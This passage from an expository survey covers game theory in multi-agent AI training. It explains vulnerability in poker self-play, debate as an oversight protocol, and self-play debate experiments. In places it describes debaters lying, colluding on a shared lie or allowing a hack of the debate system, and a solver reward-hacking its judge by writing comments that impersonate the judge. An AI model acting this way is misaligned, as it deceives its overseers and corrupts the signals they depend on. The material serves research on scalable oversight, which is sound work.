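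Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, and that an equilibrium strategy might not be worth having anyway. They illustrate the second point with the Lemonade Stand game, in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, however it is rotated around the ring. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes its own place in it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

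Pluribus did very well against strangers, while DORA did very badly. To explain Pluribus's success, Facebook AI points out that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude. MacQueen and Wright explain the difference more precisely using vulnerability, the gap between what an agent earns with its training partners and the worst it could earn with new ones.

### Vulnerability and the loss of correlation

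Suppose training produces a set of strategies s, one for each player. Write sᵢ for player i's own strategy, uᵢ for its expected payoff, and S′ for the set of strategies that new opponents might use. The vulnerability of player i is

Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min over s′ in S′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′).

The formula assumes that the new opponents choose their actions independently. If S′ includes every possible partner, a player trained to hunt stag has a vulnerability of 4 − 0 = 4, and one trained to hunt hare has a vulnerability of 3 − 3 = 0. If S′ contains only partners who learned to hunt stag, the stag hunter's vulnerability is also 0. Any claim about how safe a strategy is with strangers therefore has to specify which partners S′ includes.

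Players can also lose out when no strangers are involved, because extracting one player's average strategy from a coarse correlated equilibrium discards its coordination with the other players' strategies. MacQueen and Wright call the extracted strategy a marginal strategy, and use this game to show that marginal strategies may not form an equilibrium.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
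| **b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the players choose a together half the time and b together the other half. Each earns 0.5 on average. If the row player always chose a, it would earn 0 on average, and if it always chose b, it would earn −0.5, so it has no reason to commit to either. The same holds for the column player. Each player's marginal strategy is a fair coin flip, but if they flip separate coins, they mismatch half the time and earn −0.25 each on average. The row player would then do better by always choosing a.

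### Two conditions that limit vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright identify two properties that together prevent these losses. One is that the game is close to a constant-sum polymatrix game. In a polymatrix game, each player in effect plays a separate two-player game with every opponent, takes the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs also add up to a constant, and the marginal strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so losing the correlation does no harm. If the payoffs of an n-player game always stay within δ of those in such a game, the marginal strategies still form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 2(n + 1)δ by changing strategy alone.

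Being a constant-sum polymatrix game isn't enough to protect a player from strangers. The three-player Offense-Defense game is exactly of this type, yet Player 0 can lose 2β if both attackers attack it at once. In equilibrium, each attacker could gain β in its two-player game with Player 0 by attacking, and doesn't only because it would lose β in its game with the other attacker.

The missing property is subgame stability. A polymatrix game has it to within γ if, in every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any one of the two-player games taken alone. In Offense-Defense, γ is β. With both properties, the vulnerability of a marginal strategy, even if new opponents can do anything, is at most

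(n − 1)γ + 2δ,

provided that the stability also extends to approximate equilibria of the polymatrix game, with an error of up to 2nδ.

The proof applies two-player theory to each opponent in turn. Each pairwise game in the polymatrix game is constant-sum, so an opponent who could gain at most γ by switching strategies can lower the player's payoff by at most γ. Payoffs from different opponents add up, so n − 1 opponents can lower it by at most (n − 1)γ. Replacing the real payoffs with the polymatrix ones can introduce an error of up to δ in both the training payoff and the worst-case payoff. In Offense-Defense, δ is zero and the bound is 2β, which is exactly what Player 0 can lose.

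Many games lack these properties across all strategies, but may have them among the strategies players actually learn. MacQueen and Wright give the example of Bad Card, a simplified poker game. A player who stays in with a bad card loses the same amount whether one or both opponents stay in, and wins only if both fold, so the player's payoff can't be written as a sum of separate payoffs from the two opponents. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and once those folds are removed, the game becomes a constant-sum polymatrix game. A version of the theorem requires the properties only among learned strategies, but its guarantee then holds only against opponents who also learned by self-play.

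### The evidence from Leduc poker

Texas hold'em is too large for anyone to check these conditions directly, so MacQueen and Wright used a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained strategies with CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm from the same family as the one Pluribus used. They did 30 batches of 30 runs, starting each run from a different random strategy. For each batch, they searched for a polymatrix game that matched the payoffs and was as stable as possible.

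On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, so the bound for three players is about 0.026. When the researchers played strategies from separate runs against each other, the bounds averaged 2.5 times the largest loss they found, so the typical loss was about 0.01. The strategies were also closer to equilibrium than earlier work suggested. No player could gain more than 0.013 by changing strategy alone, whereas a 2010 study reported 0.130 for an older version of the algorithm. In a small version of Hanabi, where strategies from separate runs are highly vulnerable, both δ and γ were much larger.

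MacQueen and Wright conjecture that Texas hold'em resembles Leduc poker in this respect, at least among good players, whether they learned from self-play or from other people. This would explain why Pluribus could play with strangers. But their experiments used only opponents trained with CFR+. Professionals might play outside the range of strategies that self-play finds, and so might two players who secretly cooperate against a third. The Leduc results don't limit how much such a pair could win.

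## Is debate a two-player zero-sum game?

Debate needs only two players, and Irving and colleagues chose its rewards so that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning over the judge. The two may give the same answer. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running a debate.

Debate aims to settle questions whose full justification is far too long for the judge to read. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test them all. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater points to a wrong half. The first debater then splits that half the same way.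 After 100 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it. If the first debater lied about the total and its opponent picked a wrong half every time, the first debater ends up defending a false claim that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. On its own, such a judge can answer questions in the class P, and it can answer questions in NP if someone supplies a solution to check. If the debaters play optimally over polynomially many turns, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of polynomial length. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy because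 they don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### The guarantee covers the score

If the judge never changes and gives the debaters rewards of r and 1 − r, debate is a two-player constant-sum game and the minimax guarantee applies. If the debaters also speak in random order, neither has an advantage, so an equilibrium strategy gets an average reward of at least 1/2 against any opponent.

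That guarantee covers the debater's score, but the overseer wants true answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this difference in a simple model. Each debater gives an answer between 0% and 100%, then the two take turns revealing facts, which they can't falsify. The judge updates its belief correctly on each fact but will hear only a few. A debater's payoff is the distance from the judge's final belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from that belief to the debater's own answer.

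In a small version of one of their examples, three switches are all on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. The right answer is therefore 100%. Before the debate, the judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being on. Each debater may reveal one switch or say something irrelevant.

| Switches revealed | Judge's belief that the number is odd |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 98% |
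| Two | 1% |

Whoever speaks last controls the verdict. If the opponent revealed a switch, the last speaker can leave the overseer's belief at 98% or reveal another switch and bring it down to 1%. If the opponent said something irrelevant, the last speaker can choose between 3% and 98%. Because the speaking order is random, these advantages cancel, and any two answers between 3% and 98% give each debater an expected payoff of zero. Both debaters answering 3% is an equilibrium, and so is both answering 98%. The two equilibria have the same value, as they must in a two-player zero-sum game, but the 3% answer is nearly the opposite of the truth, which is 100%. Answering 100% even has a slightly lower expected payoff than answering 98%.

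Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers in this model always form such an interval, and that the debate's worst-case error is at least half the interval's width. They therefore suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But the test can miss failures. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, there is only one optimal answer and the order doesn't matter, but the answer can still be wrong if one side has more good evidence than fits in the debate. In this model, debate is certain to find the truth when each debater alone has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact.

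In Irving and colleagues' own demonstration, too, the honest debater sometimes lost even though both sides played close to optimally. An honest debater and a liar revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Both debaters chose their pixels by an extensive tree search, and the liar won on 11% of the images.

### A judge that learns

Many proposals train the judge too. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which reports on experiments with Claude 2, the judge trains on questions with known answers to predict which answer is correct, while the debaters learn to persuade it. The debaters' interests are still opposed, but that is no longer enough to guarantee convergence to equilibrium. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium replaces the opponent's past strategies with their average, which is valid only if the payoffs stay the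 same in every round. When the judge changes, an average over the whole run mixes strategies that suited different judges.

The judge can also be seen as a third player, with an interest in accuracy that neither debater shares. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares this game to cheap talk, in which an informed party sends messages that don't directly affect payoffs to someone with different interests. Such games have a babbling equilibrium, in which the debaters say nothing informative because the judge ignores them, and the judge ignores them because they say nothing informative. The paper proves that a judge who must allow for the worst equilibrium between the debaters can do no better than one who hears no debate.

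This result concerns the worst equilibrium, and debate usually has others. It also assumes that sending a message doesn't directly affect a debater's payoff and that nobody can check what the message says. Irving and colleagues made the related point in 2018 that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the judge never sees the coin. In the Anthropic experiments, a program checked whether each quotation came from the text under discussion, which gave the judge more reliable evidence than the debaters' word.

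### Penalties and other rewards

Developers often want debaters to be brief or readable as well as persuasive, so they add terms to the rewards. Suppose the debaters use strategies s₁ and s₂ and pay penalties c₁ and c₂ that depend only on their own strategies. Their payoffs are

r − c₁(s₁) and 1 − r − c₂(s₂),

which no longer add up to a constant. But we can add c₂(s₂) to the first debater's payoff and c₁(s₁) to the second's. Each debater's best reply stays the same, because the added term depends only on what the other debater does. The new payoffs add up to 1. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game, and low regret still leads to them.

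The security guarantee becomes a little weaker. If v is the first debater's value in the modified game, its equilibrium strategy earns at least v − c₂(s₂) in the original one, where c₂(s₂) is the opponent's penalty. An opponent willing to accept an extra 0.1 in penalties could therefore reduce the first debater's payoff by up to 0.1.

The Anthropic experiments fit this pattern. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, plus a rating of its own argument from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of text. The debaters wrote without seeing each other's arguments, so neither could affect the other's rating. (Further experiments found that the extra rating was unnecessary.)

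When one debater speaks first, however, that debater can influence the other's length penalty. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess, but set no limit on the solution. The critic's strategy is a plan for replying to every possible solution, and the critic needs more words to answer some solutions than others.

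An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The solver can write a plain or a tangled solution, and both contain errors. The critic sees the solution and writes a short or long critique. A long one lowers the critic's payoff by 0.4. The solver's payoff is listed first.

| | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain solution** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.35 |
| **Tangled solution** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 |

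Without the penalty, the critic would earn 0.8 by exposing a tangled solution at length, so the solver would do better to write plainly. With the penalty, there is one equilibrium in which the solver writes a tangled solution, the critic always replies briefly, and each earns 0.5. In another, the critic plans to answer any tangled solution at length, so the solver writes plainly and earns 0.25. If the game were constant-sum, the solver would earn the same in both equilibria. The second equilibrium is fragile because a critic that actually faced a tangled solution would earn more by replying briefly.

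In both equilibria the critic is brief, neither debater is penalized, and the rewards add up to 1. A developer who looked only at the rewards given during training would wrongly conclude that the game was constant-sum, so the test must also cover the rewards the debaters would have received for moves they avoided. If the penalty were only 0.1, the critic would still benefit from writing a long critique of a tangled solution, and the difficulty would disappear.

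Kenton and colleagues also replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 if its output broke the required format. This penalty breaks the constant sum too, but it should do less harm, because a debater can avoid it whatever its opponent does and gains nothing by incurring it.

### Collusion and draws

Debaters in a constant-sum debate gain nothing in total by colluding. Irving and colleagues point out that this holds even if the debaters remember earlier debates, so they can't gain by agreeing to take turns winning. It would no longer hold if the judge rewarded both debaters for being honest. The judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that could hack the computer running the debate so that both sides win forever. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the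 attempt, but it might prefer to let the hack succeed.

Draws don't break the zero-sum structure if each debater gets half the reward. If neither gets anything for a draw, as in Shapley's game, both benefit from pushing the judge into a verdict, even an unjustified one. If each gets more than half, both benefit from confusing the judge. The reward for a draw matters because the Anthropic agenda lets debates end undecided, so that an argument too complicated to refute doesn't win by default.

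### More than two debaters

Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of agents for each step of a debate, so that no agent would have to defend an earlier agent's lie. The judge would pick a winner within each pair, which keeps each pair's rewards opposed. But the verdict on one pair can depend on what earlier pairs said, so the game doesn't split into separate two-player games, and the convergence guarantee for two-player zero-sum games no longer applies.

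*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives an example of how much the number of debaters can matter. A question has one true and one false answer. The debaters take turns choosing an answer, each seeing the earlier choices, and then present evidence for their choices. The human takes all evidence at face value, so the answer with more supporters wins. True claims are slightly easier to support, so the true answer wins ties. The human then rewards one randomly chosen supporter of the winning answer. Each debater wants this reward and also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

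With two debaters, any disagreement is a tie, and the truthful debater wins ties. A debater who lies against a truthful opponent therefore earns no reward, so both debaters tell the truth.

With three debaters, there are no ties. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win and has a one-in-two chance of the reward either way, so it follows its slight preference and lies. The second debater can foresee this. If the first has told the truth, the second has a one-in-two chance of the reward by lying and only a one-in-three chance by agreeing, so it lies. The first debater would therefore earn nothing by telling the truth, because it would be the only one to do so, and it lies as well.

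Sornwanee proves that the debaters all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly wish the human well, the pattern reverses, so two well-meaning debaters both give the false answer. Real judges aren't this naive and real models don't reason backwards this precisely, so this isn't a good basis for choosing the number of debaters. But the example shows that an arbitrarily small interest in the human's result can determine whether every debater lies, and that adding a debater can make the outcome worse.

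### Training that stops short of equilibrium

Even in a debate with two debaters, a fixed judge and exactly opposed rewards, the debaters need to learn to play near-optimally. Irving and colleagues describe how training might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how, so one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of old opponents may prevent this, but Irving and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to.

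Stopping close to equilibrium may not be enough either. A nearly optimal strategy can lose only a little to any opponent, but the theory does not guarantee that it is nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would miss some arguments but not try to mislead, though they admitted that this was far from a solid argument. A debater that expects to lose may also gamble on a misleading claim, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly.

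### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the second debater has to know which half of the range contains the error, but a real debater may not know where the error is. Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and a fast test shows that it isn't. The test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into intervals, and assert that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which, so the liar will probably win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

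*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) responds by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without ever having to find the flaw.

1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives its probability.
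2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim itself, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it got the direction wrong.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 on it.
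5. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim, and the prover wins or loses according to how far, and in which direction, the estimator's probability was off.

The prover also receives a small initial reward, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with its opening answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so the game is zero-sum.

In the example of the large number, the estimator can assign each of q intervals a 1/q chance of containing a factor. The prover can't do better than guess, so it will probably choose an interval without one, where the estimator is off by only 1/q. The prover therefore gains very little by lying.

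The protocol relies on two assumptions, provability and stability. Provability means that some strategy available to the prover correctly answers the main question and every subclaim in the argument. Stability, measured by a number ρ, means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

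If both assumptions hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. The corresponding result for the estimator needs neither assumption. For every prover strategy, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(probability that the prover is right) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a larger estimator can make η as small as desired. A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument therefore does badly. So does an honest prover that has only an unstable argument, and in such cases the protocol gives up useful answers for safety.

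These results explain why the theory's target is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. The prover can commit first because honesty works against every estimator. The estimator has to go second because the proof builds it from many copies of the prover it faces. The order can matter here because each side uses a single strategy, whereas von Neumann's theorem, which makes the order irrelevant in finite zero-sum games, lets players randomise over their strategies.

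Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that at such an equilibrium the prover is right on almost all questions, and that a developer can tell from the prover's payoff whether training worked. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the relevant maximum payoff is 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover whose payoff averages 0.015 must be right on at least 96% of questions if η is negligible, but one that averages 0.008 might be right on only about half.

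This reading is valid only if the estimator is about as good as the one in the theorem. Against a poorly trained estimator, a prover could earn 0.015 by exploiting its mistakes. The theorem doesn't show how to train a good one. Its proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, by constructing it with a no-regret method that nobody could run because it needs the true answers at every step. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Because the difference in payoff between an honest and a dishonest prover is on the order of 1/ρ^d, a developer needs about ρ^d debates to detect it.

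Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove some of these difficulties for the same class of problems. The first debater again divides its claim into subclaims, but also states which of them are true. Its opponent can either win at once, by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the studies support its conclusion when fewer than half do. It must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies it counted as supporting, so an opponent that picks a study at random from that group has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie.

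In general, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level and 1/ρ^d overall, so it is enough to repeat the debate about ρ^d times, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the human's judgments as a black box. Their guarantee also applies to each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to give good results only on average.

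The most important change for self-play is that following the protocol honestly is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. A learner's best strategy therefore stays the same when its opponent changes, which removes the usual cause of cycling. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they haven't tested it.

### Debate as one enormous game

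Chen and colleagues apply the no-regret theory to debate by treating every possible speech as an action and using the noisy best-reply oracle described earlier. If the debate isn't constant-sum, though, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues therefore also study internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time the player used it. If every player's internal regret is low, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which excludes dominated actions. But in a very large game, low internal regret is meaningless by itself. A debater that picks its words at random talks gibberish, but its internal regret is tiny because it says each possible sentence so rarely that replacing any one of them would gain almost nothing. Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that keeps both kinds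 of regret low, with bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) uses the fact that almost all strings of words are useless in a debate. It assumes that every action in a small, unknown set of r good actions earns more than any action outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm starts with a single action and repeatedly adds the best replies that its oracle finds. Under this assumption, every best reply is in the good set, so the algorithm never has to consider more than r actions. Its swap regret, a stronger version of internal regret, grows as √(T r³ log r) over T rounds, however many useless actions there are.

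The good set still has to be small. With r = 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing until the debaters have played about seven billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest grammatical sentences as an example of a good set, but there are far more than 1,000 of those. The oracle is also a strong assumption, since it has to find the best of all possible speeches. The attacks on KataGo show that a well-trained program can be far from finding the best move even in a much simpler game.

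### Debaters that have to learn what convinces the judge

These analyses assume an oracle that knows how the judge will react, so the debaters never have to learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this learning is the central problem, because a winning strategy is useless if training can't find it. In their model, a Proposer answers a new question in each round and defends its answer, a Responder attacks it, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers. Success means the Proposer gives few wrong answers.

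The Proposer loses a round when the judge rejects its answer, and the Responder loses when the judge accepts it. In some rounds, called irrefutable, the Proposer gives the right answer with arguments that no reply can defeat, so even a perfect Responder would lose. Lechner and colleagues define the Responder's regret as its number of losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. This standard is stricter than the best-fixed-action regret used so far, because it compares the Responder with a perfect one in every round. The Proposer's regret is its number of losses, since a Proposer that knew the judge would never lose.

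Let T be the number of rounds, U the number of irrefutable ones, and L₁ and L₂ the losses of the Proposer and the Responder. The Proposer makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so it makes at most T − U in total. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = L₁ + L₂. Therefore

number of mistakes ≤ L₁ + (L₂ − U),

which is the sum of the two regrets. If both debaters learn well by this standard, the Proposer must give mostly right answers, provided the judge makes no errors.

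Minimising worst-case loss gives no such assurance. Lechner and colleagues show this with a single yes-or-no question repeated in every round. The Proposer supports its answer with one of two certificates, or pieces of evidence for the judge. One is sound and leads to the correct verdict whatever the Responder says. The other leads the judge to adopt whichever answer the Responder names.

| | Responder says yes | Responder says no |
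|---|---|---|
| **Sound certificate** | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| **Weak certificate** | Yes | No |

The Proposer doesn't know the correct answer or which certificate is sound, so there are four combinations to try. Its best strategy is to pick one at random, keep it as long as it wins, and switch to another when it loses.

A Responder might face an opponent that is irrefutable in every round, so its worst-case loss is T whatever it does. By that standard, all Responders are equally good, including one that always agrees with the Proposer. Suppose that Responder faces a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak certificate, which happens a quarter of the time. The Responder agrees, the judge adopts the wrong answer, and the Proposer never has a reason to change. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. But the Proposer loses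 at most 1.5 rounds on average, so a developer who tracked only its win rate would think training had gone well.

A Responder that minimises regret always contradicts the Proposer, because this wins every winnable round. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right answer and the sound certificate. It tries an average of 1.5 wrong combinations before finding this one, so it averages at most 1.5 mistakes, however long the debate continues.

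This result is an objection to a way of defining success more than to ordinary self-play. The agreeable Responder loses rounds that it could easily win, and reinforcement learning would normally reward it for starting to disagree. The danger is real, though, if a Responder is too weak to find refutations or has stopped looking for them, because the Proposer's high scores are then no evidence that its claims are true.

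Lechner and colleagues also compare opposed debaters with debaters that cooperate to minimise mistakes. Their example has one special question, on which the judge announces the correct answer whatever anyone says, and infinitely many ordinary questions, to which the answer is no. On each ordinary question, one of two certificates is sound, and nothing indicates which. Cooperating debaters answer no to every ordinary question and learn the special answer the first time it comes up, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can make T/2 mistakes.

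The comparison is less damaging to debate than it looks, because the gap comes from judging strategies only by their worst case, not from the opposition between the players. On new ordinary questions the Proposer has to guess the certificate, so in the worst case it loses half of all rounds whatever it does. Any strategy that never loses more than half counts as optimal, and the proof uses one that guesses the special answer afresh every time, ignoring earlier verdicts. A Proposer that remembered the first verdict would be equally optimal and would make at most one mistake, even with a hostile Responder.

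The recommendation to consider cooperation would also be hard to follow. The cooperating debaters share the goal of giving true answers, but nobody in the model sees the true answers during training, so a developer couldn't reward the debaters for giving them. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's approval instead would lead to the collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The findings about judge errors are more worrying, because they apply even to ideal cooperating debaters. Suppose every question has the same unknown answer, and each debater can use one of two certificates. On each question, one of the four combinations misleads the judge, and nobody knows which. If the debaters choose certificates at random, the judge is right three quarters of the time. By following the majority of past verdicts, the debaters then make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many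 rounds they play. Now suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whichever certificates the debaters use. The judge is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information about the answer, and the Proposer continues to be wrong half the time however many rounds they play.

Judge errors can do more damage when the useful evidence is hard to find. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension d as the number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperating debaters can't avoid with a perfect judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, there are problems on which every learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees a label for each example, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

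Their proof uses a question whose answer is yes if any one of 4d certificates would convince the judge. The debaters can test two certificates per round. An adversary suppresses the first k positive verdicts, so the debaters have to test each certificate k + 1 times to rule it out. With d = 10 and k = 5, they need up to 120 rounds to learn whether the answer is yes or no, compared with 20 if the judge were perfect.

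## What has happened when debaters were trained by self-play?

Only a few groups have trained debaters by self-play. Most have used reading comprehension or mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the winning answers are correct. The best-documented experiment found no clear cycling, but debaters in several experiments learned to win by exploiting the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

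### Debaters with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from self-play training, after an earlier attempt at Anthropic had found no significant improvement. The researchers trained Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, to debate questions about short stories. Two copies each defended an assigned answer in two speeches. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could see only the passages the debaters quoted from the story. At each turn, the researchers sampled two possible speeches, played out the debate after each one, and made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's assigned answer.

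The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the starting version did, although the debaters were not rewarded for the judge's accuracy. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the stories, while the models trained without an opponent mostly repeated quotations they had already used.

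Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters would refute each other's lies, but refutation seems to have contributed little here. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides by persuaders who had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as longer ones.

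Arnesen and colleagues also paired every saved version of the debater with every other. The win rate against an average version, calculated from Elo ratings, rose from 31% at the start of training to 67% at the end. Elo ratings leave out any cyclic part of the results, but cycling was unlikely anyway. The researchers generated new debates only twice, and all the versions they compared came from the last pass over a fixed collection of debates, in which the opponents couldn't react to what the debater was learning.

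### A solver and a critic at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer and trained it for much longer. Their Gemini model, of the 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the solver's final answer was right, and it stayed frozen throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a future model might surpass its supervisor.

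After training, Kenton and colleagues kept only the solver's first response from the debate. The critic was there to improve the training signal, so they mainly measured success by how often the solver was right. They compared debate training both to training against the same judge without a critic and to training on the answer key.

| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
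|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak are more important than the two-point difference, because a developer without an answer key can't stop training at the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its responses contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.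 With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

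It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As a hypothetical example of how it can be used to detect hacking, suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.66 | 0.92 |
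| MCC | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The solver's reward rises by 0.26 although it has learned no mathematics. In the actual runs, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

### Did the debaters converge?

A stable reward doesn't show that training has settled, because both players may be changing at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play. They took saved versions of the solver and critic from a run that limited critiques to 100 words, and paired each with opponents saved at the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% of the run later.

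For roughly the first 40% of the run, later solvers did better than earlier ones against the same critic. Later critics did better than earlier ones against the same solver for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at about 40%. The researchers saw no clear cycling.

Improvement against nearby opponents can't by itself rule out a cycle, as rock-paper-scissors shows. But the solver's accuracy rose over the same period, so its early improvement was real. The later part of the run, which contains twelve intervals of 5%, is harder to interpret. If the solver's win rate against a given critic drifted by one percentage point per interval, every nearby comparison would look flat even though the drift would total 12 points by the end, so a slow cycle could go unnoticed. Pairing every saved solver with every saved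 critic would be a much better test, but it would still cover only opponents that training happened to produce. KataGo's nine-round arms race showed that a good record against such opponents can mean little.

Another weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that the solver trained more slowly under debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate because training two players was otherwise less stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will also learn to hack the judge more slowly. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a slowed-down version of the run without a critic should still rise, peak and fall, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off at about 40% and held for the rest of the run. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much of the benefit came from debate itself.

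### A critic that wins too often

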